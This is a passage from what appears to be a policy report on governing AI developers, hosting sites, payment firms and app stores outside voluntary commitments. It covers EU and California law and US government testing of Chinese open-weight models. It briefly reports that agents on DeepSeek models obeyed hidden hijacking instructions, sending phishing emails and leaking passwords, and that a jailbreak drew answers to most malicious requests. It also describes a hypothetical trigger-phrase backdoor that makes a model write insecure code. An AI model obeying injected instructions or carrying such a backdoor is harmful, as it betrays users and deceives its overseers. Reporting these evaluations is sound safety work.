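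For C, the kind of model matters more than its size. If C had fine-tuned an image model to make fake nudes and sold it, the EU's new ban could apply. If C had given it away, C could argue that there was no commercial activity. Ordinary criminal law would apply in either case.

### When the actor is out of reach

A law can apply to a company even when regulators cannot make it comply. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores at about the same time, but the model weights stayed online for anyone to download.

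That sequence shows roughly what a regulator can do to a foreign developer. The regulator can make the official product harder to get, which affects most ordinary users. It can also fine the developer, but it can collect the money only if the developer has assets, customers or partners in its jurisdiction, or if a foreign court agrees to help, which courts are often unwilling to do.

A developer that wants European business has good reason to comply anyway, because banks and hospitals will hesitate to buy from a supplier in open dispute with the AI Office. This pressure affects Alibaba, which sells cloud services around the world, but has little effect on a laboratory that publishes weights for prestige and earns nothing in Europe.

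Political pressure can also protect a foreign company. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission might therefore hesitate to fine Meta, the best-known American company outside the code.

A statute can bind a person or an organisation, but a community without a legal identity, such as the people who merge models on Hugging Face, is neither. A regulator would have to identify individual account holders, often from a username and an email address, and some of them will live in countries whose governments won't cooperate.

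Domestic representatives solve only part of this. They give the regulator an address and someone who must answer its letters, and South Korea's user test at least covers large free services. Lawmakers could strengthen the requirement by making representatives liable for fines, though few firms would then agree to represent a risky client. The EU could also stop exempting open-weight models with many users from the representative requirement. A company with 30 million monthly users can afford a representative, and hobbyists would remain exempt.

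### What compliance costs a small developer

The EU's maximum fine is largest relative to turnover for smaller companies. It is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For A, 3% of turnover is $3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, around a sixth of its annual turnover. Regulators can impose less, but a start-up's investors will still consider the maximum.

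Uncertainty about what a law requires can burden firms as much as the duties themselves. The European Union admits in the regulation that the burden was heavier than expected, and lists late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities among the reasons. A large firm can pay lawyers to guess what a missing standard will require, while a firm of forty people has to wait or risk failing to comply. Postponing the rules for high-risk systems reduced that problem but left people without the protection for longer.

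Some measures can make compliance easier. The AI Office provides a template for the training summary, and the code of practice includes a model documentation form that developers could use as a guide without signing the code. The Act also lets the AI Office publish free template terms for contracts between suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation extends some of the relief for small firms to companies that have just outgrown that category, so a firm that hires a few more people doesn't immediately face the full set of rules.

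The compute thresholds still create a sudden jump in duties. A developer whose model was trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations can have two main duties, while one at 10.1 × 10^24 is subject to the whole systemic-risk regime. Legislators could add a middle tier that requires a basic test for dangerous capabilities, perhaps run by a public body so that the developer doesn't have to pay for it.

Exempting every small developer would be simpler, but it would exempt C along with the harmless majority. A narrower duty could depend on what a modifier does instead of how much computing power the modification takes. It could require anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result to say so on the download page and keep the original warnings. This would take C a few minutes. But no regulator could check thousands of anonymous accounts one by one, so the duty would work only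 if the hosting site enforced it.

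## Duties on hosts, app stores, payment firms and cloud providers

Regulators can easily find Apple, Google, Visa, the big cloud companies and the sites where anonymous volunteers publish, even if they can't find the volunteers themselves. Most people who modify models or build small apps need at least one company like these to reach users or get paid. A rule for a few intermediaries can therefore affect many people who would never negotiate with a government.

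| Intermediary | What it can observe | What it can refuse | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Files, descriptions, downloads, the uploader's account | A listing, a place in search results, a download | Upload again under another name or on another site |
| App store | The app, its description, its reviews, the developer's account | A listing, an update | Use a website, or change the app after review |
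| Payment firm | Who is selling, what they claim to sell, sums and refunds | Card payments | Take cryptocurrency or bank transfers, or charge nothing |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, how many chips it uses and for how long | An account, a server | Use a reseller, a foreign provider or a home computer |
| Inference service | The account, and each request and answer | A request, an account | Use another service or a home computer |

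The intermediary that matters most depends on the product. The companion app built on Linnet-Uncaged would lose most of its new customers if Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, and most of its income if card firms refused to process its payments. The volunteer who made Linnet-Uncaged sells nothing and has no app, so only a hosting site can make the model harder to find.

### California's rule for hosting sites

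California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits hosting sites, from January 1, 2027, from knowingly offering a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures the state requires. It applies to any website or app from which a California resident can download a system's source code or weights, whether free or paid. The law has no size threshold, so a university's download page has the same duty as Hugging Face. It does not cover an inference service that sells only output, because the service's customers download nothing.

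The disclosures are the hidden marks that SB 942 requires in images, video and audio. They contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The rule should not affect Linnet, which produces only text.

SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, removed SB 942's threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A volunteer who fine-tunes an image model and publishes it where Californians can get it is therefore a provider under the law.

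The change attracted little attention at first. In June, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed no opposition to the bill, which the state Senate had passed 33 to 1. In August, a blog post for people who publish models, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, pointed out that hosting sites' duty, which had concerned perhaps a dozen companies' systems, would now extend to image, video and audio models from anyone in the world.

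It is unclear how an open-weight model could comply. An image model's weights turn a description into a picture, and separate software then usually attaches a signed record of the picture's origin. The weights can't supply the date, and anyone who runs them at home can leave that software out. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, but further fine-tuning may remove it.

California's law requires marks only as far as they are technically feasible, but also requires them to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The August blog post argues that no mark in an open-weight model can meet that standard, because the user controls the model. It says that either the feasibility clause excuses open-weight developers entirely or the law makes it illegal to publish their models.

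A court could choose a middle option, such as requiring developers to publish image models with software that marks the output by default. Determined users would remove it, but many others would leave it on. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that legislators meant to ban open image models.

### Checking millions of models

Because of the word "knowingly", a hosting site does not break the law by hosting a file it knows nothing about. An earlier version of the rule, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*, did not include the word. But it also gives sites a reason not to test models, since they must act on any failures they find and can more easily claim ignorance if they never test.

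Testing would not be very expensive. If 300,000 of Hugging Face's three million models produce images, video or audio, and generating a few samples and checking them for marks takes five minutes per model, testing them all would take 25,000 hours of computing. At $2 an hour, that would cost $50,000, and 100 machines could finish in under 11 days.

However, the test would miss a lot. Civitai's add-ons produce nothing by themselves, so the result would depend on which larger model and software the tester chose. A model might also pass on the site's computers but produce unmarked pictures on a user's computer.

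A large site could ask uploaders to declare whether their image models mark the images they generate, test the most downloaded models, and investigate complaints. The August blog post predicts cruder measures, such as an automatic filter or a block on visitors from California. Blocking might take a site outside the definition, which depends on downloads by state residents. Blocking would be an odd choice for Hugging Face, which has customers in California, but a small foreign site might find it cheaper than any check.

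The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large platforms and camera makers, but AB 853 does not list hosting sites in that rule. If each model counts as one violation, a site that knowingly offered 1,000 unmarked image models would owe $5 million. A volunteer who made one of those models could in theory owe $150,000 after 30 days, unless marking it was not feasible. It makes little sense for a hobbyist to face a higher penalty than the site for the same file.

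Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to a requirement in the draft of SB 1000 that developers revoke a customer's licence if the customer broke the marking rules. GitHub argued that developers could not do this because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable.

Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how free-software licences work, and that the AI systems in question weren't free software anyway. WITNESS (2026), a group that works on the reliability of video and audio evidence, agreed and pointed out that the GPL, a common free-software licence, also ends when a user violates it.

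The final law mostly avoids the problem. A developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't comply, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. This procedure replaces the stricter revocation rule in SB 942, and developers don't have to look for violations.

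A mark can also disappear after a model has placed it correctly. WITNESS says that the leading type, Content Credentials, is tied to a file's exact bytes, so cropping or re-encoding a picture breaks it. In its review of material on major platforms, this was one of the most common ways the information was lost. From January 1, 2027, AB 853 also requires social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search companies with more than two million monthly users to detect the marks and show them to users. The law bars these companies from knowingly removing marks, but they can't show one that an ordinary edit has already broken.

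### Civitai and its card processor

Payment firms have already changed what a large hosting site offers, without any new law. In early May 2025, Civitai banned some adult content and tightened its rules on depicting real people. It made these changes at the request of a payment company it did not name, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the company dropped Civitai anyway.

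Civitai announced on May 20, 2025 that card payments would stop on May 23, then added that the processor had left a day early without warning (*Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, 2025). Users could no longer buy memberships or "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week and to restore card payments the next month.

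Civitai then banned all content depicting real people. It told users that specialist payment companies would continue talks only if it made this change, and that it had to finish that week.

In July a rival site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). It also switched off a feature that let people easily transfer their Civitai models to the site. Tensor.Art's announcement, quoted in the article, blamed that feature for involving it in the controversy over real people on Civitai, and cited mandatory requirements from credit card organisations. The pressure therefore also reached a site that some of the models had moved to, which a rule aimed only at Civitai could not have done.

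The result was probably good for the women depicted in these models, and it came faster than any legislature could have acted, but the process was poor. The public never saw the processor's demands, and Civitai's visitors could not find out which company had made the decision. Civitai's first set of concessions did not keep its account open. People who had uploaded lawful material, such as a model of a consenting actor, had no one to appeal to outside the site.

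A government can use the same pressure with more safeguards. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site that breaks the law. The site can contest the application, and the order must be based on a published statute. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, targets companies that keep deepfake pornography services running. A company is presumed liable if it receives evidence from a public prosecutor and does not stop serving the site within 30 days.

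Payment firms have little power over people who give their work away. They can threaten the income of a site that sells image credits, but a volunteer who shares a file in a private chat group has no payment account for them to close.

### App stores and platforms

Apple and Google already have rules that cover most undressing apps. Google's rules specifically ban apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. The Tech Transparency Project's two surveys of image apps showed that enforcement is weak.

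App reviewers see the app that the developer submits, but its images usually come from a model on the developer's server. The developer can change that model after approval without submitting anything to the store. To catch this, a store would have to retest approved apps, starting with those that appear in searches for terms such as "undress". The researchers did this with a small team, so Apple and Google could too. Both companies earn commission on many in-app sales, which gives them some financial reason to be slow.

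Removing an app from a store has no effect on websites. Sites for making fake nudes received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a San Francisco lawsuit cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The figure is old and counts visits rather than people, but many users evidently did not need an app store.

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that carry users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, which apply even to platforms that have never signed an AI commitment.

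The Act helps only after somebody has posted the image and the victim knows about it. An app that sends a fake nude to a teenager's phone has not published anything, and the Act does not require a hosting site to remove a model that generates such images. The word "identical" in the Act also leaves room for evasion, since a cropped copy is a different file.

British law goes further on sexual images of children, which are illegal to make or possess even if a model produced them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. An add-on trained for this purpose would count, even if it were only a few megabytes. A general image model that someone could misuse would not, so a hosting site would not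 have to remove ordinary models to comply.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

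Such checks are most useful for large training runs. Linnet's original training would take about 2,000 top-end chips roughly ten weeks at typical efficiency. A cloud provider would notice a customer that big and would normally know who was paying. Removing Linnet's refusals with a dataset of five million tokens might take a few chips about an hour. That job would look like thousands of other small ones, and the provider generally doesn't read what its customers run.

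The 2024 proposal would also have missed most of the actors outside the commitments. It applied to foreign customers of American companies, so an American hobbyist would not have had to prove anything, and a Chinese laboratory could have used a Chinese cloud or its own chips. Customers could have hidden their identities by renting through shell companies.

An inference service also sees the requests, so a rule could require it to verify only customers who want help with risky subjects, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Verifying every customer would intrude more on privacy, since people ask chatbots about illnesses and marriages that they would not discuss under their own names.

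None of this affects a model that runs on a personal computer, because its user needs no cloud account. The company that supplied the model file was the last one that could have intervened.

### Objections and evidence on removals

Hosts may remove lawful models along with unlawful ones, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful model but usually lose nothing by taking down a lawful one. Civitai and Tensor.Art restricted whole categories instead of judging each file. In July 2025, under pressure from payment firms, the games site itch.io hid all its adult content from search, including games that broke no rule.

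Lawmakers can reduce the risk that hosts remove too much by narrowly defining what they must refuse and requiring them to give reasons and hear complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to explain removals to the people affected, and it requires larger platforms to run a complaints system. Hosts would still remove some material wrongly, but uploaders could get mistakes corrected.

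Critics also object to private companies deciding what people may say or make. Weidmann's complaint about a "very small set of entities" applies to card networks and app stores at least as well as to AI developers. But these companies already make such decisions, and in Civitai's case they did so without a legal standard to follow. A statute moves the main decision to legislators, whom voters can remove. AB 853 also requires a site to consider only whether a model marks its output, which leaves the site little room to impose its own preferences.

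The objection that these duties would concentrate the market is harder to answer. Small sites may close if they have to test thousands of models, and their users would move to Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying. Nvidia would then supply much of the world's AI hardware and control the world's largest collection of open models. Exempting small sites would help them survive, but it would also let uploaders avoid testing by using those sites. A reasonable compromise would require small sites to act on specific complaints and only large sites to test models themselves. AB 853 has no such tiers, although its use of the word "knowingly" may have a similar effect in practice.

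Users may move to less cooperative hosts, and the evidence on whether removals last is mixed. Most of the models that Civitai deleted did not reappear on Hugging Face, but undressing apps were still easy to find in the app stores three months after the first survey.

Removals would probably last longer if hosts cooperated. A site can share a short digital fingerprint of a file it has removed, and other sites can then block the same file automatically. Compressing or merging the model changes the fingerprint, so somebody would still have to look for altered copies. Sharing fingerprints would at least stop the easiest kind of re-upload and would cost far less than testing every model.

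## Wider membership, open-source stewards and testing without consent

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, roughly nine times as many as had signed the code for general-purpose models by September. According to the European Commission, about half of the 190 are small and recent companies. Others include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and a Romanian county council.

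### A code with a section for deployers

Independent experts wrote the code with participants who had answered a public call, including model providers, associations of deployers, academics and civil society groups. One working group dealt with providers and another with deployers. The European Commission published the code in June 2026, with one section for providers and one for deployers.

Providers promise to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce so that software can detect them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Deployers promise to label deepfakes and any AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A newspaper doesn't have to label an article that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for.

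According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), an organisation can sign the providers' section, the deployers' section or both, but it can't choose individual commitments. If the companion app sent users AI-made selfies of a character, its maker could sign the providers' section. A newspaper that publishes a synthetic picture of a politician would sign the deployers' section.

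Model developers and companies that sell marking tools may sign the providers' section too, although the duty to mark content doesn't bind them directly. Some companies in the middle of the AI supply chain have joined as a result. Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models, signed both sections, and Multiverse Computing, a Spanish firm that compresses other developers' models, signed as a provider.

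Hugging Face, Civitai, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are on neither list. The code has no section for hosting sites, so if Hugging Face signed, the code would cover only the company's own generative systems, as with the general-purpose code.

### Why so many organisations signed

Far more organisations could sign one of the two European codes than the other. Perhaps a hundred companies provide general-purpose models in the EU, whereas many thousands of businesses almost certainly publish AI-generated pictures or text. The transparency code may therefore have attracted a smaller share of its possible signatories, but it has attracted more kinds of organisation, which matters more here.

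Meta is a better comparison because it refused to sign the general-purpose code in July 2025 but signed the providers' section of this one a year later. Both codes fall under the same law and the same regulator. Labelling is a much narrower subject, and Meta was already working on it through industry groups, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta still complained that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", and Google warned about regulatory complexity when it signed.

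One company's change of mind is weak evidence, and companies probably signed more because of the law than because of the code's narrow subject. The duties to mark and label content took effect on August 2, 2026, whether or not a company signed. As with the general-purpose code, signing is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

Civitai's child-safety promise to the charity Thorn also concerned a narrow subject, and the site seems to have enforced it. But material showing child abuse is illegal in most countries. In both cases, the signatories mostly promised to do what the law already required of someone. These cases therefore don't show that 190 organisations would sign a text on emotional dependence or dangerous capabilities, where the law requires much less.

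It is too early to judge whether the transparency code works. Its two task forces were not due to start until September, and EU legislators had agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to mark their output. Researchers could already check easily by generating one picture with each signatory's image system, looking for the mark, then cropping the picture and looking again.

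### A legal category for open-source communities

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, which must fix flaws and can face large fines. A charity that looks after free software could hardly meet the same obligations, so legislators created a category with lighter duties, called the open-source software steward.

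A steward must meet all of these conditions:

- It is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, and not the product's manufacturer.
- Its purpose includes giving sustained support to the development of particular open-source products.
- Those products are intended for commercial use.
- It ensures that the products remain viable.

A steward has to write a security policy, encourage developers to report flaws, and cooperate with the authorities. If it takes part in development, it also has to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but can't fine it. The Act's reporting rules for manufacturers began to apply on September 11, 2026. Most of the Act, including the article on stewards, applies from December 11, 2027.

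The foundation planned for the OpenClaw agent fits this category fairly well, because it would be a legal person and businesses can use the agent commercially. As a natural person, Peter Steinberger could not have been a steward while he ran the project himself. If the foundation began selling OpenClaw under its own name, it might become a manufacturer, with heavier duties and possible fines.

As a steward, the foundation would need a policy for flaws like the one that let attackers take over a user's installation through a malicious link. If anyone were exploiting such a flaw, the foundation would have to report it. The malicious add-ons are a harder case, since other people wrote them and the foundation would only list them.

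Hugging Face fits the steward category less well. The Act's recitals state that hosting software in an open repository does not by itself amount to putting it on the market. Hugging Face might be a steward for some of the software libraries it maintains, but that would not make it responsible for the three million models on its site.

The hobbyist who made Linnet-Uncaged could not qualify as a steward, since only a legal person can be one. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights counts as open-source software under the Act, which defines such software by its openly shared source code. In any case, the Act concerns flaws that let an attacker do something the user doesn't want. A model without refusals has no such flaw, because it does what its maker intended.

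Legislators could still copy the idea for AI. A "model steward" might be anyone who maintains a popular family of derivatives, including the volunteers who publish most of the compressed copies. Stewards could have to give a contact address, keep the original licence and warnings on every copy, and answer questions from the authorities. Individuals would have to be eligible, and without fines they would need some other reason to join. A hosting site could give them one by ranking stewards' models higher in its search results.

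### Testing models without the developer

A government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing, and it also tests closed models under voluntary agreements. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

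For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to make sure that a faulty setup was not lowering the model's scores. It sent nothing to Z.AI's service, so the company could not see the questions or give the testers special treatment.

The American side of the comparison was harder to arrange. To measure the full abilities of models such as GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off that are not available to the public. The developers presumably supplied these versions, so even a test of an absent developer depended partly on companies that cooperate.

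CAISI published its first large test of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

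The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, somebody hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than those running on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round refusals, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

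CAISI has tested at least four more Chinese models since then, the last of them with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Developer | Results published | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
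| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | July 2026 | Level with an American model about six months older |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, far behind the best American models |

The tests also covered censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI (2025) asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A deployer that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

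None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks.

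It then puts the models' abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. To measure the lag in months, CAISI looked for the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

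The choice of tests makes a large difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. It scored 74% on a public coding test, close to Opus 4.6's 79%, but only 44% against 60% on a private coding test that CAISI wrote. The private result is probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to a public test. CAISI also fixed its tests in advance, which stopped it from picking those that suited American models.

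The eight-month gap does not apply to every purpose. GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of an American model only four months older, and the British institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index shows it holding steady.

### Motive and method

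Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the first DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That introduction makes the results hard to read as neutral. The testing body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks now include assessing adversaries' systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

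*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece". Hartford makes Dolphin, a well-known family of models with fewer refusals, so he belongs to one of the communities that governments have not negotiated with. He says CAISI found no backdoor or spyware, and he objects that it used secret tests nobody can reproduce and left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He also says it blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer without sending data anywhere.

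That last distinction is right, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model. His complaint about open models is only partly right, because gpt-oss has open weights. But a single American open model is a weak comparison group. Outsiders can't check secret tests, but a developer can't train on them either. A second tester with its own private tasks would help, as would publishing the old tasks once CAISI has replaced them.

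CAISI's later results are the best evidence against the charge that it simply says what Washington wants. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also published Z.AI's own claims alongside its findings. But CAISI chooses whose models to test, and a programme devoted to Chinese models reveals little about the risks of Western ones. Including Mistral's and Nvidia's open models in the same series would make the comparisons fairer and more useful to deployers.

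### What publication can change

Kimi K3 was the only model in the table that the testers examined before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before the weights were due, so Moonshot could still have withheld them.

The testers gave K3 a simulated company network to attack, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the attack was easier than most real ones. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single set of 41 tasks.

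Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports. Nothing suggests the findings changed its plans. A test result doesn't oblige a company to act, and four days was very little time to retrain a model.

After a model's weights are released, a published test can still influence people other than the developer. A deployer that reads about the hijacking results can keep DeepSeek's model away from its customers' email, and an inference service can add a filter. Companies with weak networks can fix the flaws that a model like K3 can exploit. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations before the government buys a model. A developer could therefore lose sales because of a bad result.

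Lawmakers can use the results too. In August, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited the Kimi K3 assessment in a letter to the Commerce Department complaining that CAISI had no leader. In November, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. A warning about GLM-5.2 won't reach a company that doesn't know a supplier's product contains it.

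The committee also warned that Chinese models might behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For instance, a model could pass every test but write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears. Hartford points out that nobody has found such a backdoor, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

Refusal tests on an original open-weight model also fail to cover copies whose refusals somebody has removed. CAISI tested only the originals, and it acknowledges that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. Governments could test the altered copies too, again without anyone's consent. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on his own, so a government institute should be able to measure each year how much dangerous help the most downloaded ones give.

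The same approach works for apps. The Tech Transparency Project tested undressing apps by downloading them, and a regulator could open accounts on companion apps to see how the characters treat a user who claims to be 13. A company might notice the testing and make its app behave better while it lasts, so the testers would need to look like ordinary customers.

### Who could speak for the absent actors

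A government can learn what a model does by testing it, but testing gives the model's makers and users no say in the rules. To have a say, they need a representative with the power to keep any promises it makes.

The foundation behind OpenClaw would have that power only over its official release, not over other people's copies of the code. Hugging Face has more power over volunteers than anyone else, since it can change its terms of service and remove their files. But it doesn't represent them, because they did not choose it and its interests will often differ from theirs, particularly once Nvidia owns it.

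Open-weight companies signed a joint letter that Microsoft published in July 2026, but its roughly 270 signatories did not elect or authorise anyone to negotiate for them. The signatories also include OpenAI and Google, which already have seats. A smaller association of laboratories such as Reflection AI and Ai2 might represent open developers better. Its members could vote on a negotiating mandate, and each laboratory would still sign for itself.

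Deployers could work through trade associations, as they did when the EU's experts drafted the transparency code. An association can negotiate a text on behalf of hundreds of small companies and make compliance a condition of membership, but it may not enforce that condition. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked this way, and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

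Asking people who modify models as a hobby for their views on the commitments is more realistic than asking them to sign. Officials could publish a draft, invite comments from anyone, and ask some of the most active modifiers what they would and would not do. Weidmann and Hartford would probably object to most of the draft, but they could also point out which rules a determined person could easily get around. Officials ought to know this before they adopt the rules.

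### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord addresses every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but officials have not yet offered non-signatories a clear way to take part. Reuters reported that officials met with the six signatories when setting the first deadlines.

Companies outside the accord may have to follow it anyway. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that customers could write the accord's terms into contracts, insurers and courts could treat them as the normal standard of care, and legislators could copy them. A small laboratory would then have to meet terms it had no chance to dispute.

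The signatories have agreed to develop common standards, and that work would be the natural point to let others in. If Congress turns the accord into law, those outside it will at least be able to lobby and give evidence. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord required officials to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November 2026. A new definition could change which companies fall under existing federal laws, but the order does not require officials to publish their draft.

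### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Reuters, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

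The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side's account of the meeting mentions open weights or a testing requirement for companies.

Companies do not take part in this dialogue, but it may be the most promising way to reach DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A Chinese developer can ignore an invitation from London or Washington much more easily than an instruction from Beijing. If the two governments agreed on even a short list of tests, such as whether a model can help somebody make a pandemic virus, China could require its developers to run them before publishing any weights. The United States would need a law or another voluntary agreement to do the equivalent, and the current accord would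 cover only six companies.
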